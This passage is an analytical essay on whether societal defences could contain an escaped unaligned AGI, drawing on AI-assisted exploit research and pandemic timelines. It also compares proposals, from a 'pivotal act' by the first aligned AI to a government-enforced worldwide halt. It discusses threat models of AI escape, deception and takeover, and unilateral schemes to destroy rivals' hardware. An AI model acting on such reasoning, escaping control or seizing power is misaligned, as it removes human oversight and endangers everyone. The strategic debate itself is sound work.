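An early aligned AI cannot guard everything, so the damage a later unaligned one could do depends partly on how vulnerable the rest of the world is. If power stations, hospitals, laboratories and banks were hard enough to attack, a builder might lose control of an AGI without causing a worldwide disaster. Active prevention would then not be the only adequate response, and careless builders could go ahead with less risk to everyone else.

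### Adapting to AI instead of restricting it

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of measure. Some change what AI can do or who can get it, such as rules on training, safeguards inside a model, and gradual release. Others, which the paper calls adaptation, reduce the harm from a given capability once people have it. The distinction comes from climate policy, which separates cutting emissions from preparing for a warmer climate.

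"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" argues that limits on capability weaken as access spreads. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. A rule fixed at GPT-3's level would have covered smaller and smaller developers over time, as a fixed limit on training compute does. The paper argues that adaptation should complement limits, not replace them.

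Adaptation can work at three points. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI harder or less attractive, defence stops that use from doing its first harm, and remedy keeps the first harm from growing. If a criminal uses AI to write convincing fake emails to a company's staff, the company can make staff contact details hard to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise such emails (defence), and keep false documents on its servers in case the criminal gets in anyway (remedy).

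Bernardi and colleagues also apply the scheme to loss of control. In their scenario, institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems to decide better, until people can no longer oversee it. Governments could keep AI out of some high-stakes roles until it has proved trustworthy, require human approval for the gravest decisions, and remove AI decision-makers that do harm. These measures make sense for a gradual loss of control, in which institutions still work well enough to notice their mistakes. They help less against an AGI that escapes from a careless builder, since it would act without being given a role. Remedy is also impossible after an irreversible catastrophe, so protection would depend entirely on avoidance and defence.

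Defenders need time as well as ideas. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the lag between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people can prepare for what they know attackers will soon be able to do. Toner thinks trying to permanently stop a fixed capability from spreading would be ineffective and oppressive. She compares it to controlling nuclear weapons if a bomb took less and less uranium to build. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

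Delaying the release of open models can lengthen the buffer by giving defenders more time before attackers have the capability, and better forecasts can lengthen it by letting defenders start earlier. Defenders can also use frontier models while attackers have only older ones. Bernardi and colleagues recommend this too, citing Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin calls the wider programme "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up the technologies that favour defence instead of slowing down technology in general.

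Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and therefore want it to become central, with alignment as only one part of a broad portfolio. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* argues for resilience on the grounds that it spreads defences across society, while nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint. It also warns that if governments fail to invest in resilience, they will have to take harsher and less effective measures later.

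Kapoor and colleagues also believe that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in AI, will limit how fast AI transforms society. This is reassuring about many of AI's effects, but the same limit applies to defences. A hospital has to find the money for a new security system, approve it and train people to use it, while an escaped AGI needs nobody's approval. Slow institutions may therefore slow the defenders more than the attacker.

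Toner does not extend her argument to AI takeover, where she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work. Societies have long experience of criminals and terrorists getting better tools, but none of machines cleverer than people. Even with misuse, she is pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. Someone who accepts her case against permanent nonproliferation therefore needs a separate reason to think defences could contain an unaligned AGI.

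### When defences would fail

Prevention is necessary if some form of conflict between powerful AIs favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and somebody can prepare for it with few resources or without being noticed.

Whether aligned AIs could defend themselves depends partly on how much intelligence matters in a conflict. If two AIs fight with fleets of drones and one is considerably cleverer, the other might make up the difference with more drones. If 10% more is enough, aligned AIs with most of the world's resources are fairly safe. If it takes a hundred times as many, those resources may not be enough. The price of weapons also matters, because governments can sometimes restrict weapons that are expensive and conspicuous, as they have with nuclear weapons. A weapon that an AGI could design and produce for a few hundred dollars would be much harder to ban.

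Even if most forms of conflict favoured defence, the defenders could still lose, because the attacker chooses where to fight. If aligned AIs secured every computer in the world, an unaligned one could turn to persuasion or biological attacks. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a similar "many-to-one" problem, in which defenders must protect many weak points but an attacker needs only one. It still considers using aligned AI as a protective "wrapper", because a decisive advantage for defence in the most important areas could reduce the need for difficult agreements to pause development.

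New technology can also change which side has the advantage. Armoured knights dominated European battlefields until longbows and firearms made them vulnerable, and AI that speeds up research could bring such reversals much more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten possible forms of conflict and each has an independent 95% chance of favouring defence. There is then a 60% chance that all ten favour defence. If new inventions cause all ten outcomes to be redrawn four more times at the same odds, the chance that defence has the advantage in every form throughout falls to 8%.

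But an advantage in one form of conflict rarely decides a whole war. Russia could choose among many ways of attacking Ukraine in 2022 but still failed to conquer it. German submarines did enormous damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany still lost. If only one in five of the forms of conflict that favour the attacker would decide the whole war, the 60% in the example rises to 90%, and the 8% rises to 60%.

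Past wars may be a poor guide to how well defences would hold against AGI, because the attackers usually wanted to rule or rob their victims and needed some of them alive. Russia's nuclear weapons could destroy Ukraine, but using them would also ruin what Russia is trying to take. An unaligned AGI might have no use for people, farmland or breathable air. Wars between very unequal sides also tend to end quickly or never start, so the long wars that people remember make attack and defence look more evenly matched than they often are. The historical record is still some evidence that there aren't many decisive weapons, but an attacker would need only one, and the record is much weaker evidence that none exists.

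Steven Byrnes, the alignment researcher whose views resemble Herd's, adds that bad AGIs would have advantages over good ones in a conflict. In a passage that Max Ra quotes in a comment on Byrnes's introduction to brain-like AGI, Byrnes argues that out-of-control AGIs can steal resources, deceive people and institutions, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts. He also argues that they don't have to coordinate people who disagree.

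Besides having to obey the law, an aligned AI would have to overcome mistrust and cost. The people in charge of an electricity grid can't be certain that a defensive AI is aligned, so they may reasonably refuse to let it make changes without supervision. Defences may also go unfunded, because a small company whose computers an escaped AGI could hide on bears only a tiny share of the danger and so has little reason to spend much on preventing it. Governments could pay for such defences or require them, but they would have to do so before the danger was obvious to voters.

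### Cybersecurity as a test

Computer security offers the best current evidence because attackers and defenders both already use AI. In October 2026, Epoch AI published an experiment on the *patch gap*, the time between a security fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A person only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

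Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than two days; the fastest took 12 hours. The whole Firefox project, including preparation and early tests, cost over $100,000. No provider's safeguards stopped it. Spending a similar amount on Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack, although the researchers warn that better prompts or a stronger open model might have succeeded.

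These results complicate the idea of an adaptation buffer. Anthropic and OpenAI give defenders early access to their best models so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers find them, which is the kind of preparation Toner recommends. But attackers can learn from every published repair where to look. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, describes fixing a flaw in open-source software and seeing attempts to exploit it on his web server within minutes. He found that his AI agents could work out the attack from a rough idea of the problem, without seeing the fix. Criminals may not need to build such systems themselves, since Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, reports on a framework designed for this purpose.

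Defenders can respond by keeping fixes private until they are ready and then delivering them faster. Firefox and Chrome now send updates every week. Suppose each fix becomes public at a random time during the week and every user gets it in the next update. The table shows how often an attacker would be ready before the update, and how long users would be exposed on average.

| Updates | Time to build an attack | Fixes the attacker beats | Average exposure per fix |
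|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 2 days | 71% | 1.8 days |
| Weekly | 12 hours | 93% | 3.0 days |
| Daily | 2 days | 0% | None |
| Daily | 12 hours | 50% | 3 hours |

In practice, users delay updates and developers need time to test them, so the true exposure is longer. Still, faster delivery could remove most of this advantage, at least until attackers get faster too. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models will favour attackers or defenders overall.

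Real attacks suggest that the bigger problem is getting people to use the defences they already have. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. They work faster and more thoroughly than people without such tools, but the weaknesses they exploit are not new. The NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. The attacks are currently easy to detect, although later tools may be stealthier.

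AI also helps with repairs. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed over a thousand flaws in one month. In early November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the surge in discoveries. Finding and fixing flaws can therefore keep up with AI, at least in well-staffed projects. But a fix only protects organisations that install it, and an adaptation plan that relies on organisations adopting new precautions within months must account for how many still neglect existing ones.

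Good practice may also stop being enough. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated network without human help in every run they completed. The network had stronger security than the one AISI used in April, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the public versions might not do the same. But if the lag reported in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* stays the same, people might be able to download a similarly capable model six or seven months after these two.

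The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* also points out that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker loses little if an AI agent accidentally crashes a stranger's computers, but patients could die if a hospital's own defensive agent crashed the hospital's computers. An aligned AGI might have a similar handicap on a larger scale.

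### Engineered germs

Mozilla can fix Firefox once and send the fix to 200 million users, but nobody can immunise that many people in a week. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, but British and American regulators didn't approve the first vaccines until December, and most of the world waited longer. AI might shorten the design stage further, but that stage was already short. Kapoor and colleagues say that the bottleneck for new drugs in general is often clinical trials rather than discovery. They want researchers and regulators to look for ways to make testing faster.

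Suppose a germ has infected 100 people and the number doubles every four days. If nothing slowed it, it could reach everyone on Earth in about 105 days, long before a vaccine that took eleven months. If masks, isolation and clean air stretched the doubling time to 12 days, the same spread would take about 315 days, almost as long as the vaccine. (A real outbreak would slow down as it ran out of people to infect.) Defences that work against any germ are therefore especially valuable, because people can prepare them before they know which germ they will face. Toner's examples include stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, and drugs that work against many viruses, though she stresses that she is not an expert in biosecurity.

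Defenders have one advantage in biology, which is that making a germ takes physical materials and laboratory work. An AGI would need people or laboratory robots to do that work, and somebody might notice. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can also check what their customers order, but this works only if nearly all suppliers take part, since an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for known germs had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in making them. Stockpiles, factories and monitoring systems take years to build. If the lag for biological knowledge is as short as the several months measured for other skills, it will be too late to begin preparing when the first model acquires a dangerous ability. Most of the work has to rest on forecasts, which makes the spending harder to justify.

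### How far this evidence applies to unaligned AGI

Cybersecurity and pandemics can show how quickly institutions repair known weaknesses and how much a determined defender can achieve, but not how a conflict with an unaligned AGI would go. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. Most of these actors want money, secrets or political influence, and they need a functioning world to live in, which an unaligned AGI might not.

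Societies have also usually adapted by learning from harm. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. They note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were well understood. Societies can learn this way from small AI accidents, each of which might improve the defences against the next, but not from an irreversible catastrophe.

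Even so, defences can lower the risk from each builder, for instance by leaving an escaped AGI fewer computers to break into. In the earlier example, each builder has a 5% chance of losing control. Suppose also that every escaped AGI would cause a catastrophe unless defences stopped it.

| Escaped AGIs that defences stop | Risk with 20 builders | Risk with 200 builders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | Nearly 100% |
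| 90% | 10% | 63% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% |

Defences that stop nine out of ten escaped AGIs would make a world with twenty builders far safer. But if the number of builders grew tenfold, the defences would have to let through a tenth as large a share of escaped AGIs to keep the risk at 10%. This is a good reason to combine adaptation with measures that slow the spread, as Toner recommends and as Bernardi and colleagues do too.

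The table assumes that the defences succeed or fail independently each time, but they might share a flaw that any AGI could exploit. If there were a 10% chance of such a flaw and the defences were otherwise perfect, the risk would be about 6% with 20 builders and 10% with 200. The number of builders would matter much less than whether somebody found the flaw before an unaligned AGI did, so defenders would benefit from letting aligned AIs attack their systems in controlled tests.

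## Whether an aligned AI has to do the stopping

If neither defences nor a head start are enough, somebody has to prevent careless developers from building AGI. Yudkowsky concluded in 2022 that the first developer with an aligned AGI must be the one to do it. That conclusion combines three claims:

- Somebody must actively prevent unsafe projects, because the danger won't shrink enough otherwise.
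- Prevention takes abilities that present human institutions lack and an aligned AGI would have.
- Whoever holds the first aligned AGI must use it for this purpose.

Each claim could be false even if the other two were true. If every developer adopted a cheap and reliable alignment method, nobody would need to stop anyone, even if only an AGI could do so. If governments could find and close unsafe projects with inspectors and police, prevention would still be necessary but wouldn't require an AGI. And if only an AGI could do the job, it might still be wrong for the company that built it to decide alone which projects to stop, because having the means to stop them doesn't give it the right to choose.

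### Many contributions instead of one act

Paul Christiano, who proposed using up the free energy a later AI would need, argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that aligned AI systems can also advance alignment research and convincingly demonstrate how dangerous unaligned systems are. He thinks that no single contribution has to be decisive, and that searching for a decisive act gives people an unrealistic picture of what AI companies should do.

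In the earlier example, twenty builders with a 5% risk each have a combined risk of 64%. Suppose that better methods halve the risk per builder, demonstrations persuade half of the builders to wait, and defences stop half of the systems that escape. Any one of these changes alone would lower the combined risk to about 40%, and all three together would lower it to 12%. But these contributions would have to grow with the number of builders to keep the risk that low. If cheaper training raised the number of active builders from ten to a hundred, the risk would rise to 72%.

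Yudkowsky objects that an AI able to contribute this much would already be dangerous. Christiano expects AI to become useful for alignment research well before then. He thinks systems could suggest ideas, find faults in proposals and make small corrections long before they could double the pace of AI research. He also reads Yudkowsky as saying that people couldn't check such work, and replies that in almost every field of research, checking a proposal is much easier than inventing one.

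That is true of a computer program with good tests, but less clearly true of alignment, because a method that fails only on systems stronger than any built so far would pass every test on weaker ones. Christiano concedes that companies can probably make valuable products without solving alignment, so the market may not expose a bad method until it is too late.

The case for a single act also depends on how suddenly AI improves. A developer who jumped far ahead of everyone else might be able to settle the outcome alone. If several developers reached similar abilities within months of one another, as they do now, the risk would depend on what they did together. One alignment researcher has suggested the term "AI defence system" against unaligned AI instead of "pivotal act". The term could cover a single intervention, a permanent guard or a set of tools with many owners. The AI would still have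 to be both aligned and capable enough to do the defending.

In *Racing through a minefield*, Holden Karnofsky (2022), co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives the job of stopping unsafe AI to cautious companies and governments collectively. He compares AI development to a race through a minefield in which one mine is big enough to endanger all the racers. He hopes that the cautious actors will at every point be able to "contain" the incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. The cautious actors would work on alignment, test systems for danger, make deals to avoid racing, and keep some information secret. Governments would monitor for dangerous projects and, in an emergency, shut them down.

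Safe AI could help with all of this without anyone needing a monopoly on it. But Karnofsky doesn't want cautious developers to stop building AI, because incautious ones would then probably end up with the most powerful systems. Even if alignment added only about 10% to a project's effort, he would find the situation nerve-wracking, since so many developers could decide to skip the extra work.

In July 2025 Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, told Wiblin that he strongly rejected the common view of AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would like to slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, an offer to slow down together won't restrain the developers who want to go fast, and restraining them will require outside pressure.

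### The first-strike objection

Seth Herd's scenario leaves it unclear whether even an AGI could stop the others. He expected the first owner to find a pivotal act difficult, yet thought a later attacker would probably win.

A commenter argued that it is contradictory to claim both that a first strike can win and that stopping other AI projects is infeasible. To win, an attacker must prevent anyone from building a new AI that could displace its own, and doing that is a pivotal act.

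Herd answered that a pivotal act can succeed and still be very difficult. If AI improves gradually, the act might be bloody and dangerous, so people might delay it until it would be even bloodier, and the worst AI owner might be the one who finally carries it out.

This is a good answer if owners differ in what they are willing to do. Suppose shutting down every rival project would kill ten million people. A decent government might refuse and a ruthless one might not, even with the same AGI. Feasibility can also change over time, since an attack that the first AGI couldn't manage might be easy for a stronger one five years later. And an unaligned AGI could cause a catastrophe without being able to stop people from building other AGIs, because if it killed everyone, there would be no builders left to stop.

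The objection therefore doesn't refute the proliferation argument, but it makes the conclusion harder to accept. If the act takes few resources and kills no one, proponents have to explain why later attackers would find it easier than the first owner did. If it kills people, they have to argue that it is required despite the deaths.

### Whether governments could act without an AGI

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued against an inference he had heard from dozens of people. They reasoned that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe one, so the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

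Critch accepts the premise, except that he would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows", because the original wording makes it seem that only the first group could stop anybody. He denies that the conclusion follows, because having an AGI doesn't oblige its owner to stop others directly. Before a company has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to neutral and influential people who hadn't believed them possible. Those people can then help bring in regulation.

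Several commenters replied that the people he criticised had considered this option and thought it would fail. One wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Those people pictured a world like the present one, in which they feared extinction and most organisations didn't. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they can't persuade the United Nations to care.

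Critch is right that the premise doesn't imply that an aligned AI must do the stopping. The commenters supplied the missing step, a forecast that nobody will persuade governments to act in time. The evidence for that forecast since 2022 is mixed. OpenAI's leaders have called for shared limits on superintelligence, for example, but governments still lack the political will for a worldwide halt.

Another commenter described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which having less of one means needing more of the other. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and someone who ruled the world would need no AGI, but any realistic plan requires some of both. The ability of human institutions to prevent unsafe AGI is therefore a matter of degree. Governments that already wanted to stop unsafe projects might need AI only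 to search satellite images for hidden data centres, which is a much safer task than destroying the world's GPUs against everyone's wishes.

Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* gives an example of shared prevention, an "AI immune system" in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to shut down equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. An institution that imposed this system on the world would be carrying out a pivotal act, but the same result could come about piece by piece if many states and companies each designed, built or installed a part. Critch thinks the shared approach would be safer, though he doesn't promise that humanity could coordinate well enough to do it.

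Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had chosen the example of burning GPUs to be frank that such things are scary. Another commenter argued that any system able to recognise rogue AI would have to be complicated and need constant updates, so a sufficiently clever AI could probably hack it.

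These are fair questions, but most apply equally to one company that enforces a ban with its own AGI. The company would also have to monitor the world's computers and deal with countries that refused to comply. Dividing the work among many institutions still involves coercion, but it gives more people a chance to object before anyone uses force and to correct mistakes afterwards.

### Who should hold the power to stop others

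Even if only an AGI could do the stopping, governments might resist the company that owned it. In many of the pivotal acts that Yudkowsky discusses, an AI company gains overwhelming power and uses it for a limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers. Christiano objects that the same power would let the company dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see this as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over secretly and how strongly governments would respond to the possibility.

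A company could promise to do nothing except destroy dangerous hardware. But nobody could hold it to that promise once it had succeeded, so even if the promise was sincere, states would have reason to attack before the company was ready, and war might follow.

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch argues that humanity should develop ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI leaking onto the internet or an irresponsible country building one unsafely, but that AGI developers shouldn't be the ones planning this. One of his reasons is that an AGI directing the destruction might itself be deceptive or misaligned in ways its owners didn't understand. The owner's belief that its system is aligned is a weak safeguard, because a careless builder would believe the same.

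Christiano agrees that a policy of not building powerful AI would require international coordination of a kind that has often failed, even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. In 2019 he was undecided whether humanity would meet a new challenge of this size, and the response to Covid-19 made him less confident. But he thinks a policy success, though historically unusual, is still much more likely than Yudkowsky estimates survival to be.

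A simple comparison shows why this matters. Let *a* be the chance that the first powerful AGI is aligned, *w* the chance that its owner then manages to stop everyone else, and *r* the chance of persuading governments to prevent unsafe AGI in time. A plan that relies on the pivotal act succeeds with probability *a* × *w*, so relying on governments is better if

*r* > *a* × *w*.

In an invented example, a campaign to persuade governments has a 10% chance of success. If *a* is 5% and *w* is 80%, the pivotal act has a 4% chance of success, so the campaign is the better plan. If *a* is 60% and *w* is 50%, the act has a 30% chance and is the better plan. People who are more pessimistic about alignment therefore have less reason to rely on an aligned AI.

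People could also try persuasion first and keep the act in reserve. With the pessimistic figures, this would succeed about 14% of the time, provided that preparing for the act didn't affect the campaign. But if governments learned of the plan and stopped trusting the people behind it, *r* might fall from 10% to 5%. The combined plan would then succeed about 9% of the time, which is worse than the 10% for persuasion alone. A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* described a consistent position along these lines, in which regulating AI is hard but necessary because a unilateral pivotal act would be bad.

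### How Yudkowsky and MIRI changed their position

Yudkowsky's pessimism about alignment eventually led him to favor government action too. In a March 2023 *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for a worldwide shutdown of large training runs and the computer clusters used for them. He wanted governments to limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and to lower that limit as algorithms improved. He wanted no exceptions for governments or armies.

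MIRI changed its strategy for similar reasons. It had previously put much more hope in using aligned AI to deal with the spread of AGI. It explained in its newsletter that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to halt frontier development for a very long time. In 2023, the public and politicians took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. The majority leader opened one US Senate forum by asking participants how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

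MIRI still thought this policy was very unlikely to save humanity, though more likely than any other plan it knew of. If governments weren't ready for a halt, it wanted them to prepare an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. In the book's online supplement, *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* argues that it makes no difference whether well-meaning people build superintelligence first, because nobody knows how to give such a system the goals they want.

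Yudkowsky and Soares therefore no longer build their strategy around a first developer with an aligned AGI. They still think that AGI will become buildable if nobody intervenes, that better methods will let more people build it, that one unaligned system could kill everyone, and that somebody must actively prevent this. But they no longer think that only a powerful aligned AI can prevent it.

The spread of AGI also plays a different role in the newer argument. In the 2022 argument, the danger was that a careless developer would build AGI after a careful one had succeeded. In the newer argument, even the first developer is a danger, and if each one is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, the number of developers hardly matters. Spread matters because it makes a ban harder to enforce. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* defends a ban on research because more breakthroughs might make it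 effectively impossible to stop people from building superintelligence.

Yudkowsky said in 2016 that he couldn't see how any reasonable law would delay AI for long, but in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) he argues that only law can prevent the disaster. He says a ban has to work everywhere, because a data centre in Iceland could produce a deadly superintelligence just as one anywhere else could. If somebody shut down one company, others would buy the chips it would have used. Stopping 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, rather than save 5% of humanity.

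He wants governments to use force that people can predict and avoid by obeying the rules. If North Korea built an unmonitored data centre and diplomacy failed, he would have other countries destroy it with conventional weapons. Abecassis and his colleagues at MIRI describe the countries behind their proposed agreement as a defensive military coalition and cite past cases of rivals or enemies joining forces against an urgent common threat.

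Destroying other people's computers is still the last resort, as in the example of burning GPUs, but governments would announce in advance what they would attack, and nobody would have to trust an AGI to carry out the attack. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objects that governments often use force unpredictably too. Christiano's worry about power also applies to some extent, since a coalition that controlled the world's AI chips could use that control for other purposes. But several rival states would share the control, so each could partly resist abuses by the others.

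Yudkowsky denies that a ban would require a worldwide tyranny, and cites the limits on nuclear weapons as a precedent. Those limits suggest that strict controls can coexist with ordinary politics, though the motives to build AGI may be stronger.

His new position depends heavily on persuading leaders. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that leaders who expect superintelligence to kill them and their children will sincerely keep to a treaty and help enforce it. That seems right for leaders who are convinced, but a leader who put the risk at 5% and feared a rival's intentions might decide differently. *Can a technology really be stopped?* points to technologies and trades that the United States already regulates, such as drugs, nuclear power and hair styling, which requires a licensing exam in every state. These examples show that governments can restrain industries at home, but they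 give much less reason to expect rival governments to jointly restrain themselves.

According to The Decoder's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” researchers warn*, Yudkowsky would call the book a success only if it contributed to an effective international treaty that shut AI down. Christiano's approach values partial measures much more, because each one lowers the risk somewhat even without a treaty.

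A treaty wouldn't solve the problem permanently either. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that researchers would probably find much more efficient ways to build AI eventually, or somebody would get around the ban. They hope to gain enough time, perhaps several decades, for biotechnology to make people far more intelligent. Those people would then have a chance of building superintelligence safely on the first try.

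Later builders could become a problem again at that point, since some might ignore the safe method. But by then governments would have decades of experience in finding and stopping unsafe projects, so the owner of the first aligned system might not have to act alone.

### The positions compared

The main disagreement is over who should act and how much they should depend on AGI to do it.

| Position | Premises accepted | Who should prevent | By what means |
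|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in 2022 | All seven | The first developer with an aligned AGI | A pivotal act |
| Christiano | Unaligned AI could take over irreversibly, but no single act has to prevent it | Developers, researchers and governments | Alignment research, demonstrations of danger, policy, and wide use of aligned AI |
| Karnofsky | Careless builders endanger everyone, but no single aligned AI has to contain them | Cautious companies and governments | Safety work, deals, monitoring, and defences that use safe AI |
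| Critch | Other projects would probably build unsafe AGI, but the first developer doesn't have to stop them itself | Many states and institutions | Regulation, and emergency tools for destroying hardware |
| Herd | AGI will spread until somebody stops it, with misuse as the main danger | The first people or governments to have obedient AGI | A worldwide moratorium, with AGI to enforce it |
| Yudkowsky and MIRI since 2023 | All except the premise that only an aligned AI can do the preventing | Governments, before anyone has AGI | A worldwide halt, with inspections and force against violators |
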